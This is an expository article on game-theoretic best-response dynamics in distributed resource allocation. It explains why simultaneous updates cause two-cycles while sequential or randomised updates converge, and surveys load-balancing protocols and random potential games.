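# Simultaneous and sequential best responses in distributed resource allocation, and the coordination failures of simultaneous play

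## Best responses, update schedules and strategic uncertainty

Distributed resource allocation is the division of shared resources, such as computer servers, radio channels, roads or transmission power, among many users without a central controller. The users may be people, firms, devices or programs. Each user picks its own resource, but how well it does depends on what the others pick, because servers and roads slow down as more people or programs use them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on one another, treats this situation as a game in which the users are the players and the resources they pick are their actions. A number called the payoff measures how well each player does under each combination of actions.

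Without a central controller, each player can repeatedly switch to whatever would do best against the others' last choices. Whether play settles down depends heavily on timing. When players revise one at a time, they often reach a state where no player would do better by switching alone. When they all revise at once, each responds to choices the others are abandoning, and the system can swing back and forth indefinitely. Both outcomes can occur with only two users and two servers.

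### Two users, two servers

Suppose two users each send a job to one of two identical servers, A and B. A user alone on a server waits one minute. If both pick the same server, each waits two minutes. Each user's payoff is the negative of their wait in minutes, so a higher number is better. In the table, the first number in each cell is User 1's payoff and the second is User 2's.

| | User 2 on A | User 2 on B |
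|---|---|---|
| User 1 on A | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |
| User 1 on B | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

Each user wants the server that the other is not using, which makes this an anti-coordination game. A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff if everyone else keeps their current action. If User 2 is on A, User 1's best response is B, and if User 2 is on B, it is A. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player gains by changing its own action alone. The game has two equilibria in which the users choose without randomizing. User 1 is on A and User 2 on B in one, and they are swapped in the other. In either one, a user who moved would wait two minutes instead of one. In a third, "mixed" equilibrium, each user picks a server by tossing a fair coin every time, so they collide half the time and wait a minute and a half on average.

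The example is a small *congestion game*, a game in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. In a larger one, a driver's route may use several roads, and the driver's cost is the sum of the delays on those roads.

*Best-response dynamics* is the process in which players repeatedly replace their action by a best response to the others' latest actions. That description leaves open who moves when. Under a *sequential schedule*, players update one after another, in a fixed or a random order, and each sees the result of the previous update. Under a *simultaneous schedule*, all players update in the same round, each responding to the previous round. If $a_i^t$ is player $i$'s action in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^{t-1}$ stands for everyone else's actions in the round before, the simultaneous rule is

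$$a_i^t = \arg\max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^{t-1}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. A third possibility lies between these two. In *randomised best response*, every player independently updates with some probability below one in each round and otherwise keeps its action. That probability is the *activation probability*, $p$. The computer scientists Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, allow it to differ between players and to change over time. Setting it to one for everybody gives back the simultaneous schedule. Randomised updating is one form of *damping*, a name for any rule that makes players react less strongly or less often, so that overshooting shrinks.

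Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, point out that sequential updating requires players to coordinate on an order, while simultaneous updating does not. This matters because the allocation problem arises from the lack of a coordinator, and a sequential schedule needs a person or protocol to assign turns. Under a simultaneous schedule, each player needs to know only its own payoffs and what was played in the last round.

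### Why one-at-a-time play stops

If both users start on server A and User 1 revises first, User 1 moves to server B, which is empty, because this cuts its wait from two minutes to one. User 2 revises next and stays on A, where it is now alone, because moving to B would double its wait. The users are in equilibrium after one move.

The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that something similar happens in every congestion game. His device was a *potential function*: a single number for the whole system that changes by exactly a player's own gain or loss when that player alone changes action. Write $c_r(k)$ for the cost that each user of resource $r$ bears when $k$ players use it, and $n_r$ for the number now using it. Rosenthal's potential is

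$$\Phi = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r} c_r(k).$$

The formula adds up the cost each user would face on arrival if the users of each server arrived one by one. When both users are on A, the first faces a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 2, so Φ = 3. When they are on different servers, each is the first to arrive, so Φ = 1 + 1 = 2.

When a player moves from resource $r$ to resource $s$, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's cost. The sum for $r$ loses its last term, $c_r(n_r)$, which was the player's cost before the move. The sum for $s$ gains a new last term, $c_s(n_s+1)$, which is the player's cost after the move. Nothing else in Φ changes. Φ differs from the total cost, which also includes the move's effect on other players. In the example, when one user moves away, both users save a minute, so the total wait falls from four minutes to two. Φ falls only from 3 to 2, because it changes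 only by the mover's saving.

Sequential play always stops in a game with finitely many players, finitely many actions and a potential function Φ, provided that players change action one at a time and only when the change strictly improves their payoff. Each change lowers Φ by the mover's gain, so no combination of actions can occur twice. Because there are only finitely many combinations, the changes must eventually stop. If every player keeps getting turns, nobody then has an improving move left, so the final combination is a Nash equilibrium. The order of moves does not otherwise matter, and players need not choose their best available action.

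In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley built a general theory of potential games on this idea and showed that every finite game with such a potential can be rewritten as a congestion game. Authors differ on the sign of the potential. Penna and Viennot let it fall when a player gains, as here, while Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues let it rise, so their equilibria are its local maxima rather than its local minima.

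Play that is guaranteed to stop may still take a long time to do so. If the potential takes whole-number values between zero and some maximum M, each improving move lowers it by at least one, so there can be at most M moves, but M may be enormous. Penna and Viennot give the example of max-cut games, in which each player joins one of two sides and wants to be opposite its neighbours, some of which matter more than others. They knew of no method, even a centralised one, that finds an equilibrium of every such game in a number of steps polynomial in the number of players. The hard cases are those in which the potential can take very large values.

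The guarantee also requires that players bear the same cost for the same resource. Igal Milchtaich's *Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions* (1996) drops that condition and lets each player's payoff fall at its own rate as a resource gets more crowded. Such games always have a pure equilibrium, but players who move to their best replies one at a time can cycle. Milchtaich also proved that from any starting point at least one sequence of single best replies leads to an equilibrium. Some fixed orders of play may therefore loop forever, whereas choosing the next mover at random, and breaking ties at random, eventually leads to an equilibrium.

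### What breaks when both move

If both users start on A again and revise in the same round, each sees that B is empty and expects to save a minute by moving. Either move alone would lower the potential Φ from 3 to 2. But both users move, so both end up on B and Φ is still 3. In the next round each sees that A is empty, and both move back. The system is in a *two-cycle*, a pair of states between which it alternates forever.

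Splitting the joint move into two steps shows the error. User 1 moves first, which changes the state from "both on A" to "User 1 on B, User 2 on A" and lowers Φ from 3 to 2, as User 1 expected. User 2's move then changes the state to "both on B" and raises Φ from 2 to 3. User 2 calculated the value of its move with User 1 still on A, but User 1 has left by the time the move takes effect. The potential exactly tracks a player's gain when only that player changes action, and two expected gains add up only if neither move alters the value of the other. If the users had been moving between separate pairs of servers, both could have moved in the same round and gained what they expected.

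Penna and Viennot describe the same cycle in a game where the players want to match. Two players each choose black or white and get a payoff of 1 if the colours agree and 0 otherwise. If they start with black and white and both respond at once, each switches to the other's colour, so they still differ, and the next round returns them to where they started. Swapping the names of the two colours for one player turns this into the two-server game, so with two players, simultaneous best responses can cycle whether the players want to match or to avoid each other.

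If a round of simultaneous best responses repeats the previous round exactly, every player was already playing a best response, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. Two users who start on different servers, for example, stay there under any update schedule. But simultaneous play can also cycle forever, as it does when both users start on server A. In a two-player game, User 1's choice in each round depends only on User 2's choice one round earlier, which depends only on User 1's choice one round before that. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two sequential processes running in alternation. One begins with User 1's initial choice of A, to which User 2 responds with B and User 1 then responds with A. The other begins with User 2's initial choice of A, to which User 1 responds with B and User 2 then responds with A. Each process has already reached an equilibrium, but the two equilibria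 differ, and in any given round User 1's action belongs to one and User 2's to the other.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for larger games. If two players alternate between the states (a, b) and (a′, b′), the crossed combinations (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both Nash equilibria. At each step, either player could reach an equilibrium by moving alone, but both move. With three or more players, the decomposition into two processes no longer holds, since each player responds to several others at once.

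With randomised best responses, the potential argument holds on average. When both users are on A, exactly one of them moves with probability 2p(1−p), which lowers Φ by 1. If both move or neither does, Φ stays at 3. The expected change is therefore −2p(1−p), which is negative for 0 < p < 1 and zero at p = 1. Penna and Viennot build their results on this probabilistic version of the proof. They also observe that players keep colliding if p is too high, and that the system stays unchanged for long stretches if p is too low. The expected wait depends on p and the number of users.

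### Strategic uncertainty

Both users in the example know the table and can see where the other was a moment ago, but neither knows what the other will do next. *Strategic uncertainty* means not knowing what the other players will do, even when the rules and payoffs are fully known. The term is central to *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), in which groups of people played repeated games with several equilibria. According to *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of laboratory work on such games, the term includes a player's beliefs about how well the others understand the game, how much risk they will bear, and what they believe. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes the subjects of these experiments as "uncertain only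 about each other's strategy choices".

Strategic uncertainty differs from the uncertainty of a lottery because the unknown quantity is another player's deliberate choice. To measure the difference, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues ask people what sure sum they would accept in place of playing a two-player game, and what sure sum they would accept in place of a lottery with the same possible payoffs and stated probabilities. Any gap between the two answers comes from facing a person instead of a random draw. One of their two games is a market-entry game, where entering pays if the other player stays out, and it belongs to the same family of games as the two-server example.

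If both users expect the same Nash equilibrium, each does best by playing its part in it, but the definition does not explain how they would come to share that expectation. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that having several equilibria in a game undermines the standard case that rational players must play a particular one, and even calls into question whether playing an equilibrium action is rational at all.

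Players need a principle for choosing among the equilibria. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, tested three: choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, take the action with the best worst case, or follow precedent. In the two-server example, all three fail while the users still need to coordinate. The equilibria have equal payoffs, the worst case on either server is a two-minute wait, and a past collision on A doesn't indicate which user should leave. Precedent helps only once the users are on different servers. A convention such as "User 1 takes A" would solve the problem at once, but it requires the users to have labels that both know.

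A user who plays a simultaneous best response acts as if the other user is certain to stay put. Suppose both users are on A, and User 1 thinks that User 2 will stay there with probability q. If User 1 moves to B, its expected wait is 1·q + 2·(1−q) = 2 − q minutes. If it stays on A, its expected wait is 2·q + 1·(1−q) = 1 + q minutes. Moving is better only if q is above one half, and the best-response rule sets q equal to one. Under a sequential schedule, the belief that the other user will stay is correct during each user's turn, because nobody else may move. Under a simultaneous schedule, it is false in every round of the two-cycle, and the rule gives users no way to learn from this.

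Replacing the belief with its opposite does not help either. If each user expects the other to leave server A, both stay there forever and the other server remains empty. Two users who start on the same server and apply the same deterministic rule to the same observations always make the same choice, so they never separate. A turn order or a private coin toss is enough to break this symmetry. Under randomised best response, the users toss coins only while they share a server. Once they are apart, each is already at its best response, so activating either one changes nothing.

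### Two meanings of coordination failure

Devetag and Ortmann note that economists use *coordination failure* in two senses. Players may fail to reach any equilibrium, or they may reach one that is worse for them than another that was available. Van Huyck and colleagues used the term in the second sense, which was then becoming the convention in macroeconomics, and their large groups did mostly slide towards the worst of seven equilibria. The users who swing between A and B forever fail in the first sense, since they never reach either equilibrium, and this is the sense that matters for the study of update schedules.

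A second small game, the *stag hunt*, separates the two. It goes back to a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. In Devetag and Ortmann's version, each of two players picks a risky or a safe action.

| | Player 2 risky | Player 2 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 risky | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 800 |
| Player 1 safe | 800, 0 | 800, 800 |

Both players taking the risky action is an equilibrium, and so is both taking the safe one, but both players prefer the first. The safe action pays 800, while the risky one pays 1,000 if the other player also takes it and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore take the risky action only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least 0.8. Strategic uncertainty is enough to lead sensible players to the equilibrium they like less.

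The game has a potential function too. If it is set to 0 when both play risky, it is 200 when they differ and −600 when both play safe. Its lowest point is the equilibrium that pays less, so a falling potential does not mean the players are approaching the outcome they prefer. If the two begin with different actions and move one at a time, the first mover determines which equilibrium they reach. A safe player who moves first switches to the risky action, and a risky player who moves first switches to the safe one. If they move together, they swap actions and keep swapping, as the two users do with their servers. But if both begin with the safe action, each is already playing a best response, so no schedule, whether sequential, simultaneous or randomised, will move them. Changing the order or frequency of updates can help players reach an equilibrium, but it cannot move them from a poor equilibrium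 to a better one. This limit does not matter in the two-server example, because both equilibria give each user the same one-minute wait.

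## Many users choosing between two identical servers

The two-server game extends to n users, each of whom chooses server A or B and waits one minute for every user on its server, including itself. Let a be the number of users on the fuller server and b the number on the other. A user on the fuller server waits a minutes and would wait b + 1 minutes if it alone moved, so moving shortens its wait only if a is at least b + 2. With 100 users, the equilibria in which no user randomises are therefore the 50–50 splits, where everyone waits 50 minutes.

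### When everyone moves at once

Suppose 51 users are on A and 49 are on B. If one user moved from A to B, the servers would balance. But each of the 51 users on A sees that moving would cut their wait from 51 minutes to 50, so under a simultaneous schedule all 51 move, leaving A empty and B with 100. In the next round, each user expects switching to cut their wait from 100 minutes to one, so everyone moves to A. The system then alternates between 100–0 and 0–100 forever, and every user waits 100 minutes per round, twice the wait at balance.

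Rosenthal's potential for this game is Φ = a(a+1)/2 + b(b+1)/2. It is 2,550 at the even split, 2,551 at 51–49 and 5,050 when everyone shares a server. From 51–49, one round of simultaneous best responses raises the potential from one above its minimum to its maximum.

If two users pick servers at random, half the time they start on different servers and avoid the cycle. A hundred users avoid it only if they start split exactly 50–50, which happens about 8% of the time when they pick at random. From any other split, all 100 users end up on the same server after one round.

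### How many moves taking turns requires

Under a sequential schedule, the same 100 users need 50 moves to get from 100–0 to 50–50. The first mover saves 99 minutes, the second 97, and the fiftieth saves one. These savings add up to 2,500, the fall in Φ.

A user who is already content uses up a turn without moving, so there can be more turns than moves. With 51 users on A and 49 on B, a fixed order that begins with the users on B goes through 49 turns before anyone moves. *The Fixed Server Locality Gap of Count Load Assignment Games* (2026), which studies clients choosing servers one at a time, distinguishes turns from moves in its convergence proof. A badly designed scheduler could keep offering turns to content clients forever, but if nobody wants to move during a full pass, the assignment is an equilibrium. The proof does not cover moves based on out-of-date loads.

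With n identical users and identical servers, sequential best responses take at most n moves, however many servers there are, because a user who has moved to the best available server never has a reason to leave it. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour showed in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibria* (2003) that users of different sizes can take far longer. In their model, each user is a job whose wait is the total weight on its server. A central controller decides which job moves next, and the job picks its own destination.

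The order in which jobs move affects how many moves they need to settle. Suppose four jobs weighing 1, 1, 3 and 3 all start on server A. If the heaviest dissatisfied job always moves first, a 3 moves to B and then a 1 follows, which leaves a weight of 4 on each server after two moves. If the lightest moves first, both 1s move to B, then a 3 joins them, and one of the 1s moves back, for a total of four moves. If the pattern is extended to n jobs, with two of each weight and each weight triple the one before, the lightest-first order takes n²/4 moves on two servers. For 100 jobs that is 2,500 moves, whereas the heaviest-first order never needs more than 100.

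With more servers, the lightest-first order can take exponentially many moves. For 1,000 jobs of ten different weights on 11 servers, Even-Dar and colleagues give a lower bound of more than ten trillion moves. These examples depend on extreme weights. If n jobs have whole-number weights adding up to W, best responses in any order finish within W + n moves, so 100 jobs weighing one, two or three units each need at most 400 moves.

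Identical users can also be slow to settle if sharing a server has an advantage. In *Convergence of best-response dynamics in games with conflicting congestion effects* (Feldman and Tamir, 2015), each server costs B to run and its users split that cost equally. A user on a server with load x has a total cost of x + B/x, which falls as others join until x is about √B and then rises. If B is 100, a lone user's cost is 101, two users sharing a server have a cost of 52 each, and the cost per user is lowest at a load of ten.

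One worked example has 250 users and five servers, with 246 users on the first server and one on each of the others. Users leave the first server for the second until the second holds 50. Joining the second server would then cost about 53, while joining the lone user on the third costs 52, so the third becomes the best choice. Next, 24 users move from the second server to the third, and the second has to fill again. The same happens each time another server becomes attractive, and the run takes 312 moves to put 50 users on every server. Without the running cost, it would have taken at most 250 moves.

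In general, Feldman and Tamir show that such runs can take on the order of n log(n/B) moves, which grows faster than the number of users. The logarithmic factor comes from the number of servers, because their construction puts B/2 users on each. They also prove that no run takes more than n² moves, but leave open where the worst case lies between these bounds. Play ends within about 3n/2 moves if the next to move is always the user with the highest cost among those who would gain by moving. When users differ in size, the game has no potential function and best responses may never settle.

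This difficulty does not arise with two servers and 50 moves, but each turn takes time if the next user has to wait to learn of the last move.

### Two users who toss coins

Randomised best response needs no one to hand out turns. As before, two users on the same server separate in a given round with probability 2p(1−p), the chance that exactly one of them moves. Otherwise they are still together, on the old server or the new one, and face the same situation again. If T is the expected number of rounds until they separate, then T = 1 + (1 − 2p(1−p))T, because one round always passes and the wait starts over if it fails. Solving for T gives

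$$T = \frac{1}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The two users make 2p moves per round on average, so they make 1/(1−p) moves in total before they separate.

| p | Expected rounds | Expected moves, both users together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 1 | never separate | unlimited |

The wait is shortest at p = 0.5 and is the same for p and 1 − p, but the users switch servers more often at the higher probability. At p = 0.1 they mostly stay put together, while at p = 0.9 they mostly switch together, so the lower probability is better if switches should also be kept to a minimum. If the users could have different probabilities, the best choice would be 1 for one user and 0 for the other, which separates them in a single round but again imposes a turn order.

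### A fixed probability in a large crowd

In a large crowd, chance evens out, and almost exactly a fraction p of the users on the fuller server moves in each round. Let x be the share of all users on that server. After the round it keeps (1−p)x, and the other server holds 1 − (1−p)x. If p is large enough for the movers to overshoot, the other server is now the fuller one, and the crowded share has gone from x to

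$$x' = 1 - (1-p)x.$$

At p = 0.5, a crowd that starts at 51–49 sends about a quarter of all users to the other server, whose share rises to 0.745. In the following rounds the crowded share is 0.628, 0.686 and 0.657. It settles where x′ = x, which gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The two servers then take turns holding this share, so the system is again in a two-cycle. The fuller server has two thirds of the users at p = 0.5, 52.6% at p = 0.1, and all of them at p = 1. Each round multiplies the distance between the crowded share and this value by 1 − p, so with a small p the swing is small but the system takes longer to reach it. If p = 0.1 and everyone starts on A, A's share falls to 90%, 81%, 73% and so on, and drops below half only in the seventh round.

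In *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, first presented in 2006, Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues describe users who each pick one of two servers at random and move if it has the lower load. Half the users on the fuller server then move each round (p = 0.5), and the loads tend towards a ratio of 2:1. *Performance Analysis of Dynamic Equilibria in Joint Path Selection and Congestion Control* (2025) also uses a fixed fraction. It models network traffic in which senders see the load on every path, and in each step a fixed fraction of those on worse paths moves to the least loaded one.

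The remaining swing adds little to the average wait if p is small. In the two-cycle, this wait exceeds the wait at balance by a fraction (p/(2−p))², which is 100% at p = 1, 11% at p = 0.5 and 0.3% at p = 0.1.

With finitely many users, the swing ends when chance produces an exact balance. For 100 users at p = 0.5, the number on the emptier server fluctuates around 33, as if each user had independently landed there with probability one third, and it reaches exactly 50 about once in 4,500 rounds. At p = 0.1, a round that starts with between 51 and 57 users on the fuller server ends at 50–50 with a probability between 3% and 18%, so play usually stops within a few dozen rounds. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of users, because the swing grows in proportion to that number while random fluctuations grow only with its square root. With 10,000 users and p = 0.1, an exact balance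 occurs about once in 130 million rounds. The wait can also grow exponentially when players on a network affect only their neighbours.

A fixed p fails in a large crowd because the same fraction of users moves whether the gap between the servers is two users or two thousand. A rule that responds more weakly to smaller gaps can do better. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a rule in which each user holds a probability for each of two routes. After every round, the user multiplies each probability by (1−ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, where ε is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Users therefore shift more when the costs differ more.

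For two identical routes whose cost equals their load, their result implies that a very large crowd of n users settles at a 50–50 split if the learning rate ε is below roughly 4/n, which is about 0.04 for 100 users and 0.0004 for 10,000. Above that threshold the crowd alternates between two splits, and with enough users nearly everyone takes the same route and switches to the other in the next round. Adding users can cause this even if the learning rate stays the same, because a larger crowd makes the cost differences larger.

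*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to costs that grow as the d-th power of the load. The safe rate is then about 2^(d+1)/(d·n^d), and far above it the average cost approaches 2^d times the optimum. Piliouras et al. concede that a fully informed designer could pick a rate that converges quickly, but they object that this requires knowing the exact number of users and the exact cost function, which independent users do not know.

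### Matching the probability to the gap

With two servers, users can avoid that problem if they see both loads. To balance the servers, (a−b)/2 users have to leave the fuller one. If each of its a users moves with probability p, the expected number of movers is pa, and setting the two equal gives

$$p = \frac{a-b}{2a}.$$

At 100–0 the probability is one half, at 67–33 it is about a quarter, and at 51–49 it is 1/51, so one user moves on average. The formula can also be written as ½(1 − b/a), which depends only on the ratio of the loads, so a user can apply it without knowing how many others there are.

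Users need to compare loads rather than waits, unless the two are proportional. If waits grew with the square of the load and users put the ratio of waits into the formula, their probability of switching near balance would be twice what is needed. Twice the surplus would then move, and the other server would be overloaded by the same amount.

Under the correct rule the expected loads after the round are equal, and all that remains is the randomness of the coin tosses. Let d = a − b be the gap and M the number of users who move. M has mean d/2 and variance ap(1−p). The new gap is |d − 2M|, twice the distance between M and its mean, so its typical size is

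$$2\sqrt{ap(1-p)} = \sqrt{d \cdot \frac{n}{a}}.$$

Because a is between n/2 and n, the typical gap after the next round is always between √d and √(2d), so each round shrinks the gap to roughly its square root. If a million users all start on one server, the typical gap goes from 1,000,000 to about 1,000, then 45, then 9, then 4. The shrinking stops at a gap of 2, since √(2·2) = 2, and closing that last gap depends on chance.

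With 100 users on A, about 50 move in the first round, give or take five, and the servers balance at once with a probability of 8%. A typical result is 55–45, for which the rule gives p = 10/110 = 1/11. Five of the 55 should now move. Exactly five do so 18% of the time, and otherwise the split is usually within a few users of even. The chance of balancing in the next round is 28% at 52–48 and 37% at 51–49. At 51–49, each of the 51 users on the fuller server moves with probability 1/51, and 36% of the time nobody moves. Getting from 100–0 to balance takes about four rounds on average. Most of those rounds are spent on the last few users, since getting from 51–49 to 50–50 takes nearly three.

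Even-Dar and Mansour analysed this rule in 2005, under the name BALANCE, in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*. They proved that two servers balance within an expected number of rounds of order log log n, which is about the number of times one can take the square root of n before the result is small. Their proof has the same two phases as the example. While the gap is large, each round reduces it with high probability to within a modest factor of its square root. Once it is small, the users keep trying until the servers balance. Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues later proved that if everyone starts on one of the two servers, the expected number of rounds is also at least of order log log n, because the coin tosses vary too much to bring the servers close to balance much sooner.

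BALANCE has a flaw that matters if users are selfish. Suppose the loads are 400 and 200, so that each of the 400 users should move with probability 1/4. A user who expects the other 399 to obey can work out that, if it stays, it will share the server with 299.25 others on average. If it moves, it will join 299.75. Staying is better by half a minute, so the user's best response is to ignore the coin. Even-Dar and Mansour show that nobody can gain more than one minute by deviating from BALANCE, and they remove even this incentive with a slightly smaller probability,

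$$p = \frac{a-b-1}{2a-2}.$$

In the example, the corrected probability is 199/798. A user then expects 299.5 others on either server, so it has no reason to deviate. The corrected rule converges as fast as the original, up to a constant factor. For two users on one server, both formulas give p = 0.5, which minimises the expected wait.

The corrected rule also replaces the false belief that the other users will stay put, which causes the two-cycle. Each user now expects the others to follow the same rule and responds to what they are about to do. This expectation is correct on average, and the only remaining strategic uncertainty is the outcome of the coin flips.

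Convergence can be much slower when users have different weights. Even-Dar and Mansour construct weights for which any rule that leaves users no incentive to deviate takes at least on the order of √n rounds with high probability, even on two servers. They divide the users into √n classes so that a single user outweighs all users in lighter classes combined. While a heavy class is split unevenly, all lighter users move to the less loaded server. They cannot start to balance until the heavier users have finished, so the classes settle a few at a time, from heaviest to lightest.

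### What the users must know

With two servers, a user who sees both loads also knows the average, but with more than two, seeing a pair of loads is not enough. Even-Dar and Mansour's users leave a server only if its load is above average, and they choose an underloaded server with probability proportional to how far it is below average. They therefore need to know the average load and how far each underloaded server is below it.

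In the protocol of Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, each user picks a server at random in every round. If the user's current server has load a and the picked server has a lower load b, the user moves with probability 1 − b/a. With two servers, a user on the busier one picks the other half the time, so it moves with overall probability ½(1 − b/a), the same as in BALANCE. Every server's expected load after the round is again the average, although no user knows the average.

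| Source | What a user sees | When users move | Expected time to balance, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour | Loads of all servers and the average | All in the same round | log log n + log m |
| Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues | Its own load and that of one random server | All in the same round | at most log log n + m⁴ |
| Berenbrink, Kling and colleagues | Its own load and that of one random server | Each at its own random moments | log m + m²/n |

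When users know less, the time to reach balance depends more strongly on the number of servers, m. If one server has two users, another has none and all the rest have one, nothing changes until one of the two users picks the empty server, which takes a number of rounds proportional to m. The m⁴ in the table is an upper bound, and a later protocol reduced the expected time to order log n + m log m. Approximate balance comes much sooner, and with at most n^(1/3) servers, the loads are within any chosen percentage of one another after about log log n rounds.

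A user who moves alone to a server with exactly one user fewer has the same wait as before. If the protocol allows such *neutral moves* and n users start together on one of n servers, the expected time to balance grows exponentially in √n. Near balance, most users have a server to themselves. A lone user who picks an empty server moves there with certainty, since 1 − 0/1 = 1, and leaves an empty server behind. Several users may pick the same empty server, so new collisions keep replacing the old ones. Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues therefore let users move only if the other server has at least two users fewer.

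The method in the third row of the table, from *Tight Load Balancing via Randomized Local Search* (Berenbrink, Kling and colleagues, 2017), has no rounds. Each user wakes at random moments, on average once per unit of time, checks one random server and moves if its wait would not get longer. Two users almost never wake at the same instant, so the moves happen one at a time without a controller, and no coin toss is needed to prevent overshooting. With 100 users on A, the fiftieth move comes after about 1.4 units of time on average, compared with four rounds for BALANCE. A user gets to act about once per unit of time here and about once per round in BALANCE. The result assumes that users see current loads when they wake. If the readings were old, many users could act on the same one and all move to the same server again.

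## Randomly drawn games: how often each schedule fails

In the two-server example, users swing between the servers because they are all alike, so everyone on the crowded server sees the same loads and makes the same choice. To find out whether such cycling is typical, game theorists draw payoffs at random, run a schedule on the resulting game and count how often play reaches a *pure equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

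The number of pure equilibria depends on how closely the players' interests agree. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, compare several kinds of random two-player games with m actions per player. If both players always receive the same payoff, there are m²/(2m − 1) pure equilibria on average, or about 25 with 50 actions. If the two players' payoffs are independent, the average is one, however many actions there are. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only about one game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium even with ten actions each, so players in such games usually cannot settle under any schedule.

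### Two players with a common potential

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study the most favourable of these cases. In their *random potential games*, each combination of actions has a potential value drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and every player receives that value as its payoff. Sequential best responses always stop at an equilibrium in such a game. Simultaneous best responses between two players almost never do if the players have many actions. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the number of actions is large enough, play reaches a two-cycle within

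$$\frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(3/4)}$$

steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05 this is about 10 steps.

The proof uses the fact that simultaneous play between two players consists of two sequential processes running in alternation. In the payoff table, Player 1 chooses the row and Player 2 the column. In one of the processes, Player 1 responds to Player 2's initial column by choosing the row with the highest of about m payoffs. Player 2 responds to that row by comparing the payoff Player 1 has just found with about m payoffs not yet considered. The highest of all these payoffs is equally likely to be in the initial column or among the new ones, so Player 2 returns to its initial column with probability one half. The players' actions are then best responses to each other, so the process has found an equilibrium.

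If Player 2 does not return, its new payoff is the highest of about 2m draws and so is harder to beat. The chance that the process stops at the next step is therefore 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues need only that these chances are at least 1/2. In any round, at least one of the two processes stops with probability at least 1/2, and the other follows in the next round with probability at least 1/2. They conclude that the chance of still not having reached a two-cycle after T steps is at most (3/4)^T, which gives the formula above. The detailed proof divides ε among three possible sources of error, which raises the figure for ε = 0.05 to about 14 steps.

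Both figures are generous. Multiplying the exact chances gives a probability of 1/(k+1)! that a process is still climbing after k opportunities to stop, which is 1/120 for k = 4. In very large games, the players are therefore repeating themselves by round five about 98% of the time.

This calculation treats every payoff that a player compares as a new random draw, but a player may return to an action it used long ago, whose payoffs have already been drawn. The proof therefore compares real play with a modified process in which players may choose only unused actions or the one they played two rounds earlier. The chance that the two ever differ shrinks as the number of actions grows. The proof's error bounds are small enough for ε = 0.05 only with roughly 10,000 actions, although simulations show the same behaviour with 50.

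The two processes usually stop at different equilibria because there are so many. Each state of the resulting two-cycle combines one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from the other. Each pair of equilibria gives one such cycle, so a game with 25 equilibria has 300 two-cycles.

The mismatch greatly lowers payoffs. If payoffs come from a normal distribution and each player has 50 actions, the equilibrium payoff is the highest of the 99 payoffs in its row and column. That is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the two states in the cycle have roughly average payoffs.

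Each state in the cycle is one move away from both equilibria, so the cycle ends in the first round in which exactly one player moves. Under randomised best response, this takes an expected 1/(2p(1−p)) rounds, as it did for two users sharing a server. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that a small random perturbation of the updates would restore convergence.

### Three or more players

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no theorem for more than two players, but their simulations suggest that simultaneous play then usually reaches an equilibrium, unlike in the two-player case. They drew 1,000 three-player games with 50 actions per player, repeated the test with 100 actions, and also simulated four players with 50 actions each. In potential games, nearly all runs reached an equilibrium in each setting. They conjecture that the same holds for five or more players.

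Their simulations also cover games that are close to potential games. Each payoff is drawn from a standard normal distribution, with correlation λ between any two players' payoffs for the same combination of actions. At λ = 1 the players' payoffs are identical, so the game has a potential, and at λ = 0 they are independent. With two players and 50 actions, λ had to be at least 0.9 for 90% of runs to end in a two-cycle. With 500 actions, 0.75 was enough. With three players and 50 actions, simultaneous play consistently settled in fewer than 100 rounds when λ was at least 0.9. All these simulations use normally distributed payoffs, and the authors acknowledge that other distributions could behave differently.

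A mismatch between two equilibria sustains itself only when there are two players. Suppose Players 1 and 2 are playing their parts of one equilibrium while Player 3 plays its part of another. Player 3 sees the other two agree and switches to join them. But Player 1 sees one action from each equilibrium, and neither equilibrium determines its best response to that combination. Its response may be any of its actions, so the players do not simply swap back and forth. This explains why the two-player cycle disappears, but it does not prove that play converges.

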